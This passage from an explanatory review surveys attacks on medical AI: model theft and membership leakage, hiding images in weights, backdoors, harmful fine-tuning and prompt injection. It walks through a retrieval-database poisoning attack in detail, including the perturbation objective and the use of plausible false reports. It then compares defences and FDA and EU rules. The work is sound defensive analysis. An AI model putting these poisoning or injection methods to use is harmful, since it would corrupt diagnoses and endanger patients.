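Services that return only a label probably leak less. Jagielski and colleagues varied the temperature of the teacher's answers, which resemble plain labels when the temperature is low. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of training records the attack identified to roughly a quarter, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Leakage also increased when the student's examples included near-duplicates of the teacher's, so ultrasound frames from the victim's own hospital would be riskier queries than unrelated photographs.

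An attacker who can also tamper with the victim's training data can make the leak worse. In a test on everyday photographs, adding mislabelled examples to the teacher model's training set made other records easier to identify, and the extra leakage carried over to the student model.

A copy cannot leak more information than the answers used to train it contained, so an attacker interested only in privacy would usually do better to attack the original model directly. But an attacker with a copy can study it for as long as they like without sending the patient's record to the service, and so can anyone who later obtains the copy.

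Revealing that a patient's record was in the training set can itself be sensitive, for example if every patient in the set had HIV. But the attacker must already hold the record and learns only whether it was in the set. Jagielski and colleagues did not reconstruct any records.

*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022) recovers training images from a model in a different way. The attacker works where the data is stored, compresses the images and hides them in a network's weights. The hospital then allows the network off site, believing that it contains no patient data. The attacker needs the network file itself to recover the images, because a surrogate trained on the network's outputs would be very unlikely to contain them.

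### Poisoning the database a model consults

Some medical systems look up reference material before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever searches a database for entries similar to the user's question or image and gives them to the language model along with the question. An attacker who can add entries to that database can influence diagnoses without changing the model or the patient's scan.

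Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested such an attack, M³Att, on databases that pair medical images with text. They are a different team from the one that fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful advice. Their attacker adds 40 entries, less than 1% of the database. The attacker can't see users' questions or the language model's weights, but has a sample of the database. The researchers argue that an attacker could collect this sample by using the system, but they supplied it themselves in the experiments.

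The attacker doesn't know which scans future users will submit, but medical images of one type look much alike. M³Att sorts the sample into 40 groups of similar images and averages the retriever's representations of the most typical images in each group. This gives a target μ for each group. The attacker then takes a real image x and adds faint noise δ that brings it as close as possible to the target:

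$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,\mu\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{16}{255}$$

Here f is the retriever's image encoder. An attacker without its weights can estimate the gradient by trying small random changes in opposite directions and comparing the results. This takes about three hours for all 40 images and works nearly as well as using the weights.

Each altered image is paired with a false report. Yang, Zheng and colleagues found that language models often ignore or correct blatant errors, so they had GPT-5 rewrite real reports to change details that doctors could plausibly disagree about, such as the severity of a finding. Two doctoral students in medicine struggled to pick out the false reports, with an average F1 score of 0.09 when 2 of 200 reports were false and 0.49 when 20 were.

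A poisoned entry was the top result for 32.6% of IU X-ray queries and among the top five for 75.9% when the retriever was CLIP, a common image-text model. The attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% across all models and tasks. That average includes many queries for which the system retrieved only genuine entries.

The paper rescales accuracy so that guessing scores zero. The table shows GPT-5's results converted back to ordinary accuracy and averaged over the two retrievers in the main experiment. The last column covers only queries for which the system retrieved a poisoned entry.

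| Task | No database | Clean database | Poisoned database | Poisoned entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU X-ray | 94.1% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 80.7% | 86.6% | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| Bowel tissue, nine classes | 51.5% | 92.9% | 76.0% | 11.1% or less |
| Bowel polyps, two classes | 65.7% | 84.6% | 74.4% | 65.0% |
| Lymph-node cancer | 56.6% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 50.5% |

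GPT-5 did better with the poisoned database than with none, because most of the entries it received were still genuine. A hospital that compared accuracy before and after installing the database would therefore see an improvement. But for patients whose scans matched a poisoned entry, the model usually did worse than it would have without the database.

The last column may exaggerate the harm somewhat, because the paper doesn't give GPT-5's accuracy on the same queries with a clean database, and those queries may have been harder than average. The system in these tests also retrieved only one entry per query. Retrieving five would include poisoned entries more often, but genuine entries could contradict them.

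Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried seven ways of filtering out poisoned entries, and one of them clearly weakened the attack, although they describe it as robust to all seven. Checking that each image matches its text reduced the share of queries with a poisoned entry in the top five from 75.9% to 57.9%, which still left more than half of queries affected.

### Is this an attack on the input or the system?

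M³Att is an input-level attack in the sense that it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and delivers the false report as part of the model's input, much like an injected prompt. The noise on the stored images is also an ordinary adversarial perturbation, aimed at the retriever instead of a classifier.

*Medusa* (2025) describes a clearly input-level attack. The attacker alters the image a user submits so that the retriever finds the wrong material, and computes the changes on surrogate models that share neither design nor training data with the retriever. This attacker needs access to each patient's image, whereas M³Att's attacker adds the entries once, before any patients arrive, and they affect diagnoses until someone removes them. In this respect, M³Att is closer to data poisoning.

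M³Att has no obvious place in Chang and colleagues' list of attackers' capabilities, which covers control of the training data, the model and the test data, but not of a reference database. It makes most sense to treat M³Att as an attack on the system, because the attacker needs access to a database the hospital maintains, not to a patient's scan. Checking the model file's hash would not detect the attack and retraining the model would not stop it, but deleting the 40 poisoned entries would end it. To find them, the hospital would need a record of who added each entry and which entries the model used for each answer.

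## How the attacks differ in aim, access, reach and detection

A hospital can end a database attack by deleting 40 entries, but nobody can recall a stolen model. The table compares the main attacks on the five threat-model questions, as well as when each attack happens, who bears the harm, how long the effect lasts and what remedy exists.

| Attack | Who attacks | Access and knowledge | Aim | Measure of success | When | Who bears the harm | How long it lasts | Remedy |
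|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on a scan (Finlayson and colleagues) | Doctor, insurer or drug company | The image file, plus the model or a similar one | A chosen wrong diagnosis | Fall in accuracy | In use | The patient or the payer | As long as someone relies on the image | Fingerprint images at capture |
| Prompt injection (Lee and colleagues) | Anyone who can add text to a question | The prompt | Unsafe advice | Share of conversations with unsafe advice | In use | Patients whose questions carry the text | Until someone removes the source | Remove the source |
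| Stealing a classifier (Raj and colleagues) | A customer | 5,000 queries, top labels, similar images | A working copy | Accuracy and agreement | In use | The owner | Permanently | Monitor or limit queries beforehand |
| Stealing a report generator (Shen and colleagues) | A customer | 1,500 queries, no medical images | A working copy | Similarity to radiologists' reports | In use | The owner | Permanently | Reject irrelevant images beforehand |
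| Stealing a language model (Jahan and Sun) | A customer | 48,000 questions | A working copy | Similar answers, unsafe answers | In use | The owner and the copy's users | Permanently | Monitor queries beforehand |
| Harmful fine-tuning (Yang and colleagues) | Someone who adapts and shares models | The model and all the fine-tuning data | Bad advice on one task | Change in recommendations | Before use | Any patient given that task | Until the hospital replaces the model | Install a trusted version |
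| False pretraining text (Alber and colleagues) | Anyone who can publish | Public text | False beliefs about a topic | Share of harmful passages | Before pretraining | Anyone who asks about the topic | Until the developer retrains | Filter sources, check answers |
| Weight editing (Han and colleagues) | Someone who re-uploads an open model | All the weights | One false fact | Preference for the false ending | Before download | Anyone whose answer depends on the fact | Until the hospital replaces the file | Check the hash, restore the file |
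| Backdoored prompt (Hanif and colleagues) | A contractor | The prompt's training, then a patient's image | A chosen label when the trigger appears | Share of triggered images given that label | Before use, then in use | Patients whose images carry the trigger | Until the hospital replaces the prompt | Train a new prompt |
| Backdoor in federated learning (Fime and colleagues) | A participating site | Its own updates, then a patient's image | A chosen label when the trigger appears | Share of triggered images given that label | Before use, then in use | Patients whose images carry the trigger | Until the sites retrain | Limit unusual updates, retrain |
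| Poisoned reference database (Yang, Zheng and colleagues) | Someone who can add entries | 40 entries and a sample of the database | Plausible wrong answers | Fall in accuracy | In use, before the patient arrives | Patients whose scans match an entry | Until the hospital deletes the entries | Trace and delete the entries |

### What the attacker wants

An attacker can steal a model without changing any of the diagnoses it gives, so a hospital that uses the original has nothing unusual to notice and no patients to call back. Patients are harmed only if someone then misuses the copy.

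Someone who tampers with a model wants to change its behaviour, but the change can be narrow or broad. Han and colleagues planted single false facts, while Yang and colleagues biased the answers to a whole task. An attacker who removes a model's refusals may want only correct answers. A correct explanation of how to misuse a drug is harmful, but a test of medical accuracy would count it as a success.

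The aim also determines what the attacker has to hide. A backdoored model must stay accurate on ordinary images, or the hospital will reject it before the attacker can use the trigger. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service can accept obvious damage. An attacker who steals a model doesn't alter it and only has to make the queries look normal.

A wrong diagnosis can also outlast the attack that caused it. Removing a patch from a camera lens does not correct the records of patients photographed while it was there, and if the hospital later trains a model on those records, the errors become training labels. A stolen copy of a model also lasts, whatever the owner does. Retraining the original might make the copy less useful for finding the original's weaknesses, but the copy would still work as a product.

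### Why the headline numbers have no common scale

Raj and colleagues' closest surrogate matched the victim model's predictions on 80.33% of images. Lee and colleagues' prompt injection succeeded in 94.4% of conversations, and Alber and colleagues' false vaccine articles increased harmful text by 4.8%, probably meaning percentage points. These figures measure different outcomes, so they don't show that prompt injection is the most dangerous of the three.

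Two classifiers can agree on many images even if neither is a copy of the other. The gallbladder classifier was right on 90.16% of images and the surrogate on 72.95%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 66% of images and give the same wrong answer on about 1%. They would therefore agree on about 67% of images without any copying, and probably more, because some images are hard for every model.

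Attack success rates differ in how they account for the baseline. If a model gives unsafe advice to 20% of patients normally and 60% under attack, researchers could report that result in four ways.

| Method | Calculation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under attack, as Lee and colleagues report it | 60% | 60% |
| Rise above the baseline, as Clusmann and colleagues define it | 60% − 20% | 40 percentage points |
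| Share of the possible rise, as Yang and colleagues seem to calculate it | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Relative increase | 40 / 20 | 200% |

The rates also cover different groups, since Lee and colleagues' 94.4% includes only conversations that the attacker altered, while the vaccine figure is for passages from a poisoned model that anyone might have prompted. A small increase across all users can cause more harm than a high success rate against a few.

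### What happens to 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest drugs for 10,000 patients. Tampering raises the share of patients for whom it suggests a dangerous combination from 1% to 60%, about the same change as Yang and colleagues produced in GPT-4o. The number of extra dangerous prescriptions is

$$10{,}000 \times (0.60 - 0.01) = 5{,}900$$

This calculation assumes that the model suggests drugs for every patient, the patients resemble those in the experiment, and the hospital uses the tampered model throughout. It also assumes that no clinician or pharmacist intervenes. If pharmacists stopped nine in ten of the extra prescriptions, 590 would remain. The 60% comes from about 200 test patients, so sampling error alone could move the total by nearly 700 in either direction. The calculation counts prescriptions, and not every patient who took the drugs would be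 injured.

An attacker who instead alters 50 patients' questions can harm at most those 50 patients. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, prompt injection raised the rate of unsafe advice by 90.7 percentage points, so about 45 more of the 50 would receive unsafe advice. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other attacks. The rates come from the experiments, but the numbers of altered questions (50) and of patients who ask about vaccines (500) are invented.

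| Attack | Patients exposed | Rise in bad outputs | Extra bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection into 50 questions | 50 | 90.7 points | 45 |
| False vaccine articles | 500 | About 5 points | 25 |
| Poisoned database, yes/no questions about MIMIC X-rays | 10,000 | 4.1 points | 410 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 10,000 | 59 points | 5,900 |

A bad output means something different in each row, and a wrong answer about an X-ray may matter less than a dangerous prescription. The vaccine estimate is especially uncertain because it comes from small models that had not been trained as assistants.

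An attack's reach depends on both its type and where the attacker gains access. Yang and colleagues' prompt attack left the model's weights unchanged, but a dishonest application developer could add the malicious text to every patient's prompt. With that text added, GPT-4o suggested the dangerous combination to 61.19% of patients, which would mean about 6,000 extra cases in 10,000. A backdoor alters the model that everyone uses, but 50 triggered scans can cause at most 50 of the misdiagnoses the attacker wants.

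### Attacks that reach more patients are easier to notice

Suppose a hospital reviews 20 randomly chosen outputs, and the reviewer recognises every bad one. If a share r of all outputs is bad, the chance of finding none is

$$(1-r)^{20}$$

If 60% of the fine-tuned model's outputs are bad, the review would almost certainly expose it, because the chance of finding no bad outputs is about one in 90 million. If only 45 of 10,000 outputs are bad, the review would find none 91% of the time. About 7% of the poisoned vaccine model's passages were harmful, so the review would find none 23% of the time. Finding one harmful passage would be weak evidence of poisoning, because about 2% of a clean model's passages were probably harmful too.

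The 5,900 extra prescriptions are therefore an upper estimate for a hospital that checks its model's advice. If a pharmacist noticed the pattern after 200 patients, there would be about 118. An attacker might harm more people with a smaller change that lasted for years.

The same review would reveal nothing about theft and would almost always miss a backdoor.

### How much poison does an attacker need?

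Alber and colleagues detected an effect after poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the effect on CT and X-ray recommendations grew until about 75% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and the effect on vaccination grew up to 100%. These results are compatible because the first is a share that was enough to produce a detectable effect, while the others are the shares up to which the effects kept growing.

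Much of the difference comes from the size of the datasets, because the two attacks used broadly similar amounts of text. The vaccine attack used one million tokens out of 100 billion. Yang and colleagues' 1,000 training notes averaged 696 tokens, so three quarters of them contain about 520,000 tokens, not counting the answers.

Most pretraining text also has nothing to do with vaccines. If 10 million of the 100 billion tokens came from true statements about vaccines, a million false tokens would make up about 9% of the vaccine text. In a fine-tuning set for a single task, every example is relevant, so each clean example is a direct counterexample to the harmful ones.

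The two results also measure different effects. The vaccine result is a rise of about five percentage points, while the 75% figure is the poisoned share beyond which more poison stopped strengthening the attack. If dangerous prescriptions rose in proportion to the poisoned share, a five-point rise would require poisoning only about 8% of the fine-tuning examples. That is a rough guess, but it shows that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on what counts as success.

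The baselines also differed. Alber and colleagues compared against a clean model that rarely produced harmful text, whereas Llama-2 70B seldom recommended the vaccine even before Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it. Later training can also weaken what a model learned from pretraining text, but fine-tuning comes near the end of a model's development, so less training follows it.

Adding a trigger again changes how much of the data an attacker must alter, because clean examples don't contradict what the model learns about the trigger. So no single percentage of altered data makes a medical model unsafe. A hospital has to consider how much of each dataset a given person could change. Someone who writes false articles cannot alter three quarters of a hospital's fine-tuning set, but a contractor who does the fine-tuning can alter all of it.

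### Which defences work against which attacks

Input filters check what is sent to a model, query monitoring tracks how the model is queried, and provenance records show where data and model files came from and who changed them. The table compares these three methods with two ways of checking a model's answers.

| Defence | What it examines | Altered input | Theft | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
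| Input filters and image fingerprints | A single input | Can reveal a change | Accept an ordinary scan sent by a thief | Accept the clean inputs that a tampered model misjudges |
| Query monitoring | Many queries together | Usually misses one altered scan | Can reveal unusual traffic | Reveals nothing |
| Provenance records and file hashes | The history of the data and model | Reveal nothing about a new scan | Reveal nothing, since the file is unchanged | Can reveal a replaced file or suspect source |
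| Tests on clean cases | The model's usual answers | Miss it | Miss it | Reveal broad changes but miss triggers |
| Review by clinicians or fact-checking software | Each answer | Can catch the error | Reveals nothing | Can catch some errors |

Improving one defence does not make up for lacking another. A hospital could reject every altered image and still get wrong diagnoses from a model that someone poisoned before it was installed. A company could know the source of every training image and still have its model copied by a customer who submits genuine scans. A query monitor could detect every attempt to copy a model but miss a dermatologist who alters one photograph.

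Different organisations also have to run these defences. A hospital can fingerprint a scan when it is taken, but if an outside company hosts the model, only that company sees the queries from all its customers. The developer has the best records of the training data. A hospital that buys a finished product therefore depends on the supplier for two of the three defences.

The defences overlap in places. Query monitoring might catch an attacker who sends many versions of one scan while searching for an adversarial example. Input filtering that rejects non-medical images, such as photographs of mushrooms, would hinder ADA-Steal's theft. JPEG compression, which also acts on inputs, weakened Hanif and colleagues' backdoor.

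### Would an attacker care about these categories?

One objection to this comparison is that attackers will take whichever route is easiest, even if that means just changing a report. On this view, defenders should worry about who has access and leave classifying attacks to researchers.

Chang and colleagues' survey offers some support for this. They write that an attacker who can query a model may be able to search for adversarial examples, extract private information, or send inputs that waste energy and slow the system down. These attacks have different aims, but all rely on query access. A backdoor planted through training data instead requires control over both that data and a later input. They also warn that attackers can work together and combine their access, so a list of what each can do alone may understate the danger.

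An attacker's aim rules out some attacks. A competitor who wants a copy of a model gains nothing from altering a patient's scan, however easy that is. The resources required and the risk of being caught matter when choosing among the remaining attacks.

The type of attack matters most after a break-in, because the hospital needs to know it to repair the damage. If an intruder changed 50 scans, the hospital has to restore those scans and review 50 patients. If the intruder replaced the weight file, restoring scans doesn't help, and every diagnosis since the replacement is suspect. For preventing attacks, the access an attacker needs is a better guide than the type of attack.

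### What the FDA's draft guidance covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, announced on 7 January 2025, contains nonbinding recommendations on what companies should submit when they want to market a device that uses AI.

The FDA gives seven examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect: data poisoning, "model inversion/stealing", model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. It includes backdoors and skewed fine-tuning data under model bias. It does not mention prompt injection or weight editing, but says the list is not exhaustive.

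The draft describes model stealing as using forged or altered data to replicate a model or infer details about it. That fits ADA-Steal's altered photographs but not QueryWise, which used genuine ultrasound frames. The draft groups its suggested controls under data poisoning, forged data and evasion, with no group for stealing. Watermarks that prove who owns a model appear under forged data, although they would be most useful after a theft.

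The FDA's other suggestions vary in how well they fit their threats. Hashes can show that someone changed a dataset after its owner recorded the hash, and strict input checks may stop some evasion. The FDA also suggests adversarial training against data poisoning, but training a model to resist small changes to its inputs would not teach it which medical claims are false. For forged data, it suggests secure multi-party computation, which lets organisations train a model together without revealing their data to one another. Like secure aggregation, this protects patients' privacy but could hide which participant supplied the poisoned data.

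The draft asks companies to explain how their security testing addresses the model's risks, and says the testing should at least include malformed inputs and simulated break-ins. Malformed inputs are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because its trigger can be part of a valid scan. The draft's advice on ordinary testing may help more with poisoned labels. It recommends keeping test data away from the model's developers and gives data from completely different clinical sites as an example of independence. Someone who falsified labels at one hospital would then be less likely to control the labels used to check the model.

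Monitoring after sale could catch a change that testing missed. However, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that go through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The FDA's AI guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The agency had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027. According to the security company Blue Goat Cyber, the agency released a final version of its general cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, but the AI draft still refers companies to the 2023 version.

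The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA paper acknowledges that many such devices use other companies' foundation models, and that the device makers have limited information about those models' training data or design. These makers cannot fully trace where their models' knowledge came from.

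### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which can include medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, companies must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

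- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not name model stealing. Its general requirement covers attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Theft alters none of these, so it would have to count as a confidentiality attack to be covered. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) traces unintended changes in a model's outputs to the model, its inputs or its training data. That scheme does not cover theft either, because theft does not change outputs.

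Other attacks do not fit the wording exactly. The term "model poisoning" clearly covers a tampered foundation model that a company trains further, but less clearly covers an edited model that a hospital uses without more training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues' poisoned database contains reference material, not training data. It is unclear whether a contractor hired to adapt a model counts as an unauthorised third party. Regulators could still treat these cases as attacks on system vulnerabilities or model flaws.

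These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices and other regulated products until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that high-risk systems already on the market by then will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A device with an undetected backdoor could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years.

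Companies also lack most of the technical standards they could use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to EU medical device law, which Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements duplicated across the AI Act and device law. It also wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is a committee position,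 so Article 15 and the 2028 date still stand.
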